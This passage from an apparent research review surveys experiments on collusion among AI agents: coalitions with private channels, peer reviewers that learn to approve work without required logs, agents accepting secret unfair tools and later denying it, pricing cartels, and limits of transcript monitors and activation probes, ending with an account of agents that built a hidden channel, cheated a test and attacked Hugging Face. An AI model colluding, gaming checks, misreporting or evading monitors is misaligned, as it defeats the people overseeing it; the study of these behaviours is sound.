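
Nakamura and colleagues used *Colosseum* to audit agents on three tasks with explicit control domains. In Jira, named after a program for managing software work, each agent acts for an engineer and claims one job or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed and falls with their cost and with each duplicate claim. In Hospital, some agents run departments and schedule patients over a week, while a provisioner agent moves supplies between hospitals. In Meeting, agents choose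 time slots so that as many people as possible can attend.

The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then make their choices once. This lets the researchers calculate what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the experiment.

The intended objective, Fn, is the whole team's score, and regret is again the shortfall in that score. In this example, which uses invented figures, A and B form a coalition in Jira that excludes C. The coalition's hidden objective, Fc, is the total score of A and B. The last three columns of the table give the value of the mixed objective from the first section, (1 − λ) · Fn + λ · Fc.

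| Outcome | Scores of A, B, C | Fn | Regret | Fc | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each job goes to the best-suited agent | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| A and B take the easy jobs | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B also talk C into a job it does badly | 6, 6, −6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10.8 |

A and B prefer the first outcome at λ = 0.25, the second at 0.55 and the third at 0.8. They do no harm until λ reaches 0.5, so zero regret doesn't prove that agents have no hidden objective.

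Regret measures how much the team lost but not which agents gained, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a *coalition advantage*. They first work out each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. They then subtract the coalition's average shortfall from the other agents' average. A positive result means that the coalition's members came closer to their best available scores than the other agents did. The researchers also have another language model, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

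### A private channel between two agents

In the main test, two randomly chosen agents can write to each other privately as well as on the public channel. Their instructions don't mention collusion and describe both channels the same way. For each of 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with and without the private channel. In another condition, they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint score.

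| Compared with no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the top row are weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of showing a higher advantage, so 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. The average rise in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect an effect on the agents' choices. The judge's score did rise, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably produces collusive talk across models, but not a reliable gain from collusive actions.

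The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then mostly choose as if they hadn't. Even agents instructed to collude did this. To test whether this was because other agents had already claimed the best jobs, the researchers let a coalition of Kimi K2 agents choose first. The coalition still gained little, and its members did not take better choices that were available.

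Some models may nevertheless collude when given a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues reran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task and found that the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But they picked this model because it had shown a large effect in the first test, and they treat the result as exploratory. Larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones.

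The rise in the judge's score is also hard to interpret. In one private message, an agent without instructions to collude tells its partner which job it wants and why, and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. An agent with instructions to collude proposes that the pair nudge the other agents towards the heavy work. One version of the judge's scale lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private conversation may raise the score whatever the agents say in it. The pair also had more opportunity to communicate than the agents in the control runs, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

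### What makes a coalition effective

The size of a coalition's control domain made a large difference in Hospital. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually achieved what the researchers asked of them. When told to favour themselves, they did so while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without a coalition. A principal who monitored only the hospitals' total performance would not have noticed. When told to do damage regardless of the harm to themselves, they raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of department agents had fewer options and were less successful.

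Nakamura and colleagues also had coalitions in Jira try to persuade the other agents. Presenting a poor choice as good advice helped most consistently. Claiming authority or calling in favours sometimes backfired. In the worst cases, the coalition's regret was more than 2.6 times what it had been without persuasion, because its members converged on the same job. Kimi K2 agents gained a larger advantage when told simply to maximise the coalition's score than when told to deceive and manipulate.

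In Meeting, several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it. The quality of the final schedule fell less than the spread of the belief would suggest. This is another case in which the agents' messages affected what other agents said more than what they decided.

### Two agents that check each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) devised a game that is closer to the example of components A and B, which review each other's code. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the original game and the transcripts Shi and colleagues published. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a variant with shorter conversations to study whether collusion persists once it forms.

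Two agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and a log records every tool it uses. The agents then exchange messages for five rounds and accept or reject each other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has received its peer's complete log. But a typical log is 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each message is limited to 200, so an agent can send at most 1,000 characters per episode. This is too few for the complete log, so the rules always require the agents to reject each other's work.

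The reward depends on something else. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the peer's work, whether or not the reviewer had the evidence. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting earns an expected 10p and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). In this game p is about 0.87, so

accepting earns 0.87 × 10 = 8.7, and rejecting earns 0.13 × 10 = 1.3.

After each episode the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, so an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong 87% of the time. Its instructions are to maximise reward *while complying* with the rule, so accepting disobeys them, but the feedback rewards it. The incentive to accept also grows as agents become more competent, because p rises.

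According to Luo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories (complete runs of the game) across ten models. The models differ in how much of each run their agents spend accepting each other's work. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, 41% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Competence doesn't explain this spread, because Gemma's agents solved 86% of their tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash's solved 83.5%, so Gemma's agents had slightly more to gain from accepting.

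### How the agents come to break the rule

None of the Qwen3.6-27B agents that Luo and colleagues studied accepted without the log in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third and all had by the sixth. Agents that had not yet accepted without the log did so 30% of the time after feedback that one rejection was wrong, and 83% of the time after three such rejections. Once an agent had accepted and received the reward, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

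Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues distinguished two ways for collusion to begin: the agents may agree in their messages to accept each other's work, or one agent may relax the rule privately. The private route appears in the notes that agents write to themselves after each episode. In one note, an agent that has just been told its rejection was wrong decides to read the demand for a complete log as a demand for "sufficient evidence", and in the next episode it accepts.

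Luo and colleagues analysed such notes in the published transcripts and found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote one relaxing the rule before they first accepted without evidence. Among Qwen agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the episode after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes therefore predict acceptance but may not cause it, since a model already inclined to accept may write down its reasons first. The models also differed in Cahyono's runs, where GPT-6-Luna never made an explicit agreement but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes did.

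In the earlier example, A and B each did better by reviewing strictly, no matter what the other did, so leniency required a bargain and some way to punish a breach. In the peer-verification game, by contrast, accepting adds 7.4 points to the expected reward whatever the peer does, so an agent needs no promise from its peer and no threat. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one that they had retrained to follow the rule. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its peer was also ordinary.

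The game is therefore better evidence about how agents learn to ignore a rule that lowers their reward than about whether they can keep a bargain. An agent would have the same incentive to ignore the rule if it reviewed a different stranger's work each time. The outcome is still collusion in the wider sense, because both agents score well while neither does the checking that the principal asked for. The Qwen agents approved wrong work in 10.5% of their verdicts.

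Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could send complete logs, and 47.5% of the Qwen agents' verdicts still accepted work without one. This version helps answer the objection that the rule is absurd because following it means rejecting a great deal of good work.

### An offer of an unfair advantage

In the private-channel test and the peer-verification game, agents have the means to collude from the start. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents accept such means when they are free to refuse. It uses two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that the cards match a target. The next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises the risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river. Players can also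 freeze each other for a few turns.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered one agent either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, which it would share with one partner. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. Zeng and Rudzicz tested twelve models with this offer and then varied its wording. Ten of the twelve accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The table gives acceptance rates for five of the models, first for the channel and then for the hints.

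| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral description | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only models to refuse every standard offer, yet both often accepted the same tools when the tools were not described as unfair. Someone who wanted two agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so a refusal of the standard offer is not very reassuring. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted comparable tools that were available to every player, while Claude refused those too.

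Some of the acceptance may reflect deference to the game's designer or obedience to instructions. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time when the offer no longer appeared to come from the designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instructions to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not change their answers.

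Accepting the offer did not guarantee an alliance, because the chosen partner could refuse. For the hints, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner at least 95% of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3% and 5% of their offers led to an active alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models play long series of games to study the effects of alliances. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other, and about four-fifths revealed the sender's cards. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance levelled off while its members kept earning points. The results with hints are weaker evidence of what agents would do on their own,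 because the hints in Liar's Bar tell them not to challenge their partner.

Four newer models accepted a neutrally described channel every time, but they differed when the offer was explicitly unfair. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68%, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both unfair tools. It also refused the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that could not inspect its decision, so its behaviour in an obvious test may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

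Zeng and Rudzicz later asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had accepted it. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, the two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also usually denied accepting fair tools, so its false reports are not specific to collusion, but they are still a reason not to rely on agents' own accounts of their agreements.

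The agents in these games don't work for a principal, and the harm falls on the other players. An agent that accepts a trick in a bluffing game might not accept one at its principal's expense. The rates are best read as evidence that models differ and that wording matters a great deal, not as estimates of how often components would make side agreements when working for a principal.

### How well the measures work

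A judge that reads transcripts doesn't need information about the team's objective or what each agent could have scored. Nakamura and colleagues checked their judge by having three people rate 36 conversations. When rating whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the people's median rating, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was lower for attempts to tamper with other agents' decisions elsewhere (0.37) and for persuasion, deception or manipulation (0.42). The people also disagreed among themselves, especially about manipulation. The judge did not perform detectably worse than a single human rater, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

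Measures based on actions avoid disputes about wording, but they require an exact objective and, for coalition advantage, a list of the coalition's members. A company would often have neither. These measures can also depend on small technical choices. Luo and colleagues use a strict text comparison to decide whether a complete log has arrived. When they compared only letters and digits, logs in a slightly different format also counted as complete. In the version with no message limit, the share of verdicts that accepted work without a complete log then fell from 47.5% to 35%.

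The two kinds of measure can also disagree. Across the 19 models in the private-channel test, models with a larger rise in coalition advantage did not tend to have a larger rise in the judge's score (correlation −0.24, not statistically significant). A monitor using only one measure would miss some models and wrongly flag others. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so no monitor that reads only the conversation is guaranteed to catch them.

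An alternative to reading messages is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state while the model writes. Published probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that these results are misleading. In their main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. Some agents have secret instructions to steer the committee towards the option the evidence does not support. Mohsin and Rahman score detectors by the probability that they rank a random colluding case above a random innocent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

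A test run after the vote can detect collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option scores 0.990 without identifying who was plotting, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language-model judges that read the transcript score 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to work before the vote, and researchers should count failed attempts as well as successful ones. In this experiment, 588 of 1,000 attempts failed.

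A probe may also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. In earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe design from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* could not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (it scored 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. They then trained a probe on refusers too. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read. Part of this drop may be due to inputs that differed from the probe's training data.

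Comparisons between probes and transcript readers can be unfair to the readers. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a reader that knew every agent's public position could catch only 5% of attempts when allowed one false alarm per hundred innocent committees. A probe may beat such a reader because it uses information that was never in the transcript, including the secret instruction.

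Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision. They gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices could still distinguish colluders from refusers with the instruction removed (0.73). As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Probes also identified agents whose collusive goal came from training rather than a prompt (0.995), although they may have been detecting some other effect of that training.

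### Bargaining with a coordinator

None of these experiments includes a higher-level AI that assigns work, can overrule components and has its own objective. The agents in *Colosseum* are peers. The provisioner in Hospital controls valuable supplies, but researchers gave it and its partners the same hidden objective, so they did not have to settle whose objective would prevail. The two agents in the peer-verification game receive the same reward and have nothing to divide. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, an agent can choose its partner, but both sides can only accept or refuse a fixed offer.

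The experiments therefore don't test the theories of bargaining and supervision. In the data-centre example, a researcher could score a coordinator on completed jobs and a component on the power it saves for itself, then change what each gets if they fail to agree. If Nash's model applies, the component's share should rise when the coordinator would get less without an agreement. To test Tirole's model, the researcher could gradually raise the coordinator's reward for reporting skipped maintenance and see whether it starts reporting honestly once the reward exceeds what the component can offer for its silence.

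These experiments also don't test Christiano's claim that agents trained only on the immediate evaluation of each action won't give up reward to influence a partner. *Colosseum* has no later round where a partner could return a favour, and in the peer-verification game the agents gain immediately by accepting. Liar's Bar comes closest, because an agent that lets its partner's bluff pass may give up a chance to eliminate a rival. But it compares these games with games without secret tools, and that comparison can't show whether the agents kept their promises because they expected something in return.

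## Experiments on AI agents in simulated markets

Components of a large AI system may trade with one another for computing time, bandwidth or translated documents. The company running the system may let them buy these with internal credits instead of having a higher-level AI plan every allocation. If the company scores each supplier on the credits it earns, each has its own objective, and the suppliers all earn more if none undercuts the others. Firms have the same incentive to keep prices high, and economic theory predicts what they earn if they compete and if they set prices jointly as a monopolist would. Researchers can therefore compare what AI sellers earn with these two predictions.

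### The collusion index

The competitive benchmark is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly benchmark is the profit the sellers would make if one owner set all their prices. The *collusion index* is

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If sellers would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and they actually earn 17, the index is (17 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.7. The index is 0 under competition, 1 for a perfect cartel, and negative if the sellers earn less than they would by competing.

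Many studies report prices instead of the index. The two can diverge because profit falls when prices rise above the monopoly price. Sellers then lose more from departing buyers than they gain from the higher margin.

### Learned punishment and the wording of prompts

In a well-known early study, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete using *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. After each round it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards

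profit this round + δ × (best estimated value next round),

and it occasionally tries a random price. As Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, these programs kept prices above the competitive level once they had enough time to learn. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually relented. A price cut therefore brought a brief gain followed by poor rounds, and the estimated value of cutting fell. Components A and B used the same kind of threat in the repeated game in the first section, but nobody had programmed the threat into the pricing programs.

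Sceptics doubted that firms would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it. Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues put them in a similar pricing game, where each agent saw all past prices and the demand for its own product. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, and they could communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

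Small changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions, but profits came close to the monopoly level under the first. Someone checking the first version for signs of collusion would find only an ordinary business goal.

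Agents with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a run, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage about price wars from another run, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices than without the replacement. This is stronger causal evidence than the agents' notes in the peer-verification game.

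### Sellers that can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether communication makes collusion easier. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had costs of $80, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In some sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers.

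| Condition (GPT-4.1 sellers) | Average trade price, with 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

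Sellers that could send messages asked for more, and their asking prices became more alike. A language model that read their reasoning also found more signs of coordination. But the intervals for the first two trade prices overlap, and the sellers with messages earned less. Dividing total profit by the margin per lot suggests that they sold about 43 lots per session, compared with 79 without messages. The sellers would have sold 150 lots and earned $1,500 if each had sold a lot at $90 in every round, so the collusion index is negative in both conditions.

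The overseer was another language model that read the messages. If it found strong collusion, the system limited all sellers to five characters per message. Some then sent only a "~" or a downward arrow, which could mean keeping prices steady or lowering them, but prices still fell. The overseer had almost no effect when the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking their average trade price and would decommission them if their margins were too low. This threat gave each seller its own reason to refuse low prices, so the price of $96 is weak evidence of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

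### Differences between sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo and colleagues, examines what happens when the sellers are not alike. In their theory, collusion requires each seller's discount factor to be at least

G / (G + ρL),

where G is what a seller gains by cheating for one round, L is what it loses in each later round of punishment, and ρ is the probability that its rival notices. With the scores from the first section, G is 4 − 3 = 1 and L is 3 − 1 = 2. If the rival always notices, the minimum is 1/3, as before. If the rival notices half the time, it rises to 1/2, and at one time in four it is 2/3. A seller that can't observe its rival therefore makes cheating more attractive to that rival.

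Keppo and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost $1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The instructions set each agent's discount factor at 0.95 ("patient") or 0 ("short-sighted"). Each row of the table gives the average of ten runs.

| Two sellers | Average price | Rise over competitive price |
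|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

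A rise of 22% implies a collusion index of about 0.9 under the study's demand formula, so the two patient sellers captured nearly all of the monopoly gain. In a typical run where only one seller could see its rival's prices, the rival stayed at $1.60 and the better-informed seller undercut it at $1.55. Using models of different sizes slowed agreement from about 195 rounds to 458 but barely lowered the price. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

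Pairs of a language model and a Q-learning program never reached a stable common price, and Keppo and colleagues conclude from this that such pairing prevents collusion. But unstable prices can still be high. The table's 8% for these pairs is based on the lower of the two final prices, and it is slightly above the 7% for the pair with unequal information.

The effect of adding sellers also depends on the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, but the competitive price should fall as the number of sellers rises. If the same demand formula applies, it is $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five.

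| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 | Rise over competitive price for that number | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | not within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market. An operator that went from two suppliers to three would have increased collusion. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller weakened it, but the five sellers were still charging well above the competitive price when the runs ended.

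Mixing models from different companies had no clear benefit in the double auction. Sessions with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers had an average trade price of $89.37, between the averages for GPT-4.1 alone ($91.44) and Claude alone ($88.63). The mixed group had the highest average profit, although the intervals overlap. These experiments support Drexler's case for diverse objectives and information more than his case for diverse models.

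### Whether high prices are a mistake

Sellers can end up charging high prices without any understanding between them. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that some apparent collusion among learning programs results from imperfect exploration. A program that stops trying new prices too early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. Language models might also not price competitively by default. If two of them start with high prices and each copies the other, prices can stay high without any threat of punishment. Buyers pay too much whether or not the sellers are colluding, but the remedies differ. Hiding one seller's prices from another makes punishment harder, but it doesn't help a program that explores too little to find a better price.

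Checks by Keppo and colleagues count against this explanation for DeepSeek. When given the demand formula, the model came within 5% of the correct price in 88 of 100 decisions with a competitor. Without the formula, a single seller still learned to charge within 1% of its monopoly price. Two short-sighted sellers reached the competitive price, so the model was able to find it. In the study by Fish and colleagues, the test that replaced the agents' reasoning also links high prices to concern about retaliation.

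Results from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the same game fit the objection better. Two patient sellers settled at $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. So many buyers would leave at this price that the collusion index is only about 0.14. The sellers may have been avoiding a price war, but they would have earned more together by charging less. Two short-sighted sellers settled at $1.05, barely above cost, although either could have earned more by raising its price.

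A more direct test would be to force one seller to cut its price for one round and record how the other seller responds. If the sellers are colluding through threats, the other seller should punish the cut and prices should later recover. If they are only copying each other, the cut could lower prices permanently.

### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Lin, Ojha and colleagues found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) that firms run by language models divided such a market between them. In the case with unequal costs, two firms each sold two products, A and B. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. One firm could make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Each firm came to supply nearly all of the product it could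 make more cheaply, even though they could not communicate directly.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to compare three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a fixed prohibition on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked quantities and market shares and imposed penalties. Penalties began with a warning, rose to 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension. Each round, the program also gave the firms their status and instructions for recovering it. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per regime.

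| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for market division (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

To deter collusion, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain. In this market, each firm would earn about 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 from a perfect division, a gain of 356. If the program catches collusion half the time, a fine of 35% of the 1,800 costs 630 × 0.5 = 315 on average, which is too little, but a fine of 75% costs 675, which is enough. In practice, the program imposed a penalty or took other action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs with enforced rules.

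The written prohibition lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. In the pricing game, however, an instruction to avoid collusion cut the price charged by two patient GPT-5 Mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04. One possible reason for the difference is that a seller can obey simply by lowering its price, while a firm told not to divide a market has to work out how much of its more expensive product to make. The sellers overreacted, since at $1.04 they would earn about a tenth of the normal competitive profit.

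It is unclear how much of the improvement under enforced rules came from the penalties. Firms under these rules also received specific feedback every round, while the written prohibition never changed. The program also based its penalties on the same kinds of measures that determined the firms' scores, so the firms may have learned to satisfy the measures without becoming more competitive in other ways.

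The score measures how the firms divided production, not harm to buyers. In Lin and colleagues' market, the firms often settled on outputs of about 80 and 5 for a product. The price would then be 57.5, lower than the competitive price of 63.3, and each firm would earn slightly less than it would by competing. The large "profit excess" that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round. Without rules, the firms' combined profit averaged 79,829, which competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. If a run lasted longer than that, the supposed colluders earned less than competing firms would have.

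Mixing models didn't reduce market division either. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the pairs of copies 2.98.

### One seller with a no-regret strategy

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that a single independent seller can sometimes break a cartel. In their model, N sellers repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest makes the sale. Supplying the product costs nothing, so the competitive price is 0. The AI sellers play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may keep the price at 1. One seller then switches to a *no-regret* strategy. As in Christiano's argument, this guarantees that in the long run the seller does at least about as well as the best fixed price would have done against the prices the others actually charged. Collina and colleagues imagine this seller as a person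 who sets prices by hand, but a simple learning program could use the same strategy.

Suppose ten sellers divide a total profit of 1 equally, so each earns 0.1. Because this is an equilibrium, no seller can earn more than 0.1 by switching to a different strategy, including a no-regret one. But a no-regret seller would earn more than 0.1 if the others often left their prices high. For example, if their lowest price were above 0.5 in 30% of rounds, a fixed price of 0.5 would earn at least 0.15. So their lowest price can exceed 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds, and in general it can exceed p in at most a fraction 0.1/p of them. Adding this up over all prices, the average market price can be at most

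0.1 × (1 + ln 10) ≈ 0.33.

The threats that discouraged the seller from leaving the cartel keep prices low once it leaves. With 100 sellers the limit is about 0.06, but with two it is 0.85, so one no-regret seller may not help much in a small market. If M sellers use no-regret strategies, the limit is M/e^(M−1) whatever the others do, which is about 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five.

Collina and colleagues prove the single-seller result only for cases where the seller that switches earns no more than the median profit. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay near 1, because the others may have been threatening each other and not that seller. The price can also stay near 1 if the AI sellers notice the switch and form a new equilibrium around it, since they no longer need to keep the switching seller's profit low. Language models that reread the market history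 every round may well be able to adapt like this.

A no-regret guarantee alone also doesn't rule out collusion when every seller has it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that such sellers can sustain high prices in a standard pricing game. Their prices can rise and fall together so that no *fixed* price would have been more profitable, even though undercutting at the right moments would have been. This limits how far Christiano's argument about act-based agents applies to markets. His guarantee compares the learner with fixed models that can react to their inputs, so its strength depends on the information those inputs contain about the other seller.

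*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a stricter test based on *calibrated regret*. Roughly, a seller passes if, for each price it charged, no other price would have earned more in those same rounds. Two sellers that both pass can't keep prices above the competitive level, but if only one passes, the other can still steer it towards high prices, so an auditor has to test both.

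### Markets run by one operator

Unlike a competition authority dealing with independent firms, a company that runs its own components can choose their objectives. It could instruct suppliers to consider only the current round, an instruction that removed the price rise among DeepSeek sellers. It could also hide each supplier's prices from the others, although the experiments hid them from only one side. Both changes have drawbacks. For example, a supplier that ignores the future has no reason to maintain its equipment.

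The harm is also different inside a company. If one component overpays another in internal credits, the company loses nothing directly, but it does lose if the high price prevents useful work. Under Keppo and colleagues' demand formula, about 94% of potential buyers buy at the competitive price and 82% at $1.80, so at that higher price the company loses the value of roughly one job in eight, minus what those jobs would have cost. It also loses if it later gives more resources to the components that accumulated the most credits.

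Some behaviour that looks collusive may be desirable. If each component specialises in the job it does most cheaply, the company saves money, and a rule against market division would prevent that saving. The company should instead compare what it gets for its resources with what it could get from another arrangement. If it knows suppliers' costs, it can set the prices itself, but then it may not need an internal market.

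A company can make one supplier a simple no-regret program, although this offers little protection against collusion when there are only two suppliers. Enforced rules may be more useful in small markets, since they worked with two firms. But if the company has a higher-level AI enforce the rules, the suppliers may be able to offer it free computing time in exchange for ignoring their prices.

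## Observations from running systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents' objectives and usually gave them a way to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability created their own communication channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents used the channel to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

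The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. By then, its agents had been leaving each other messages during training for about two months.

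### How a common aim spread

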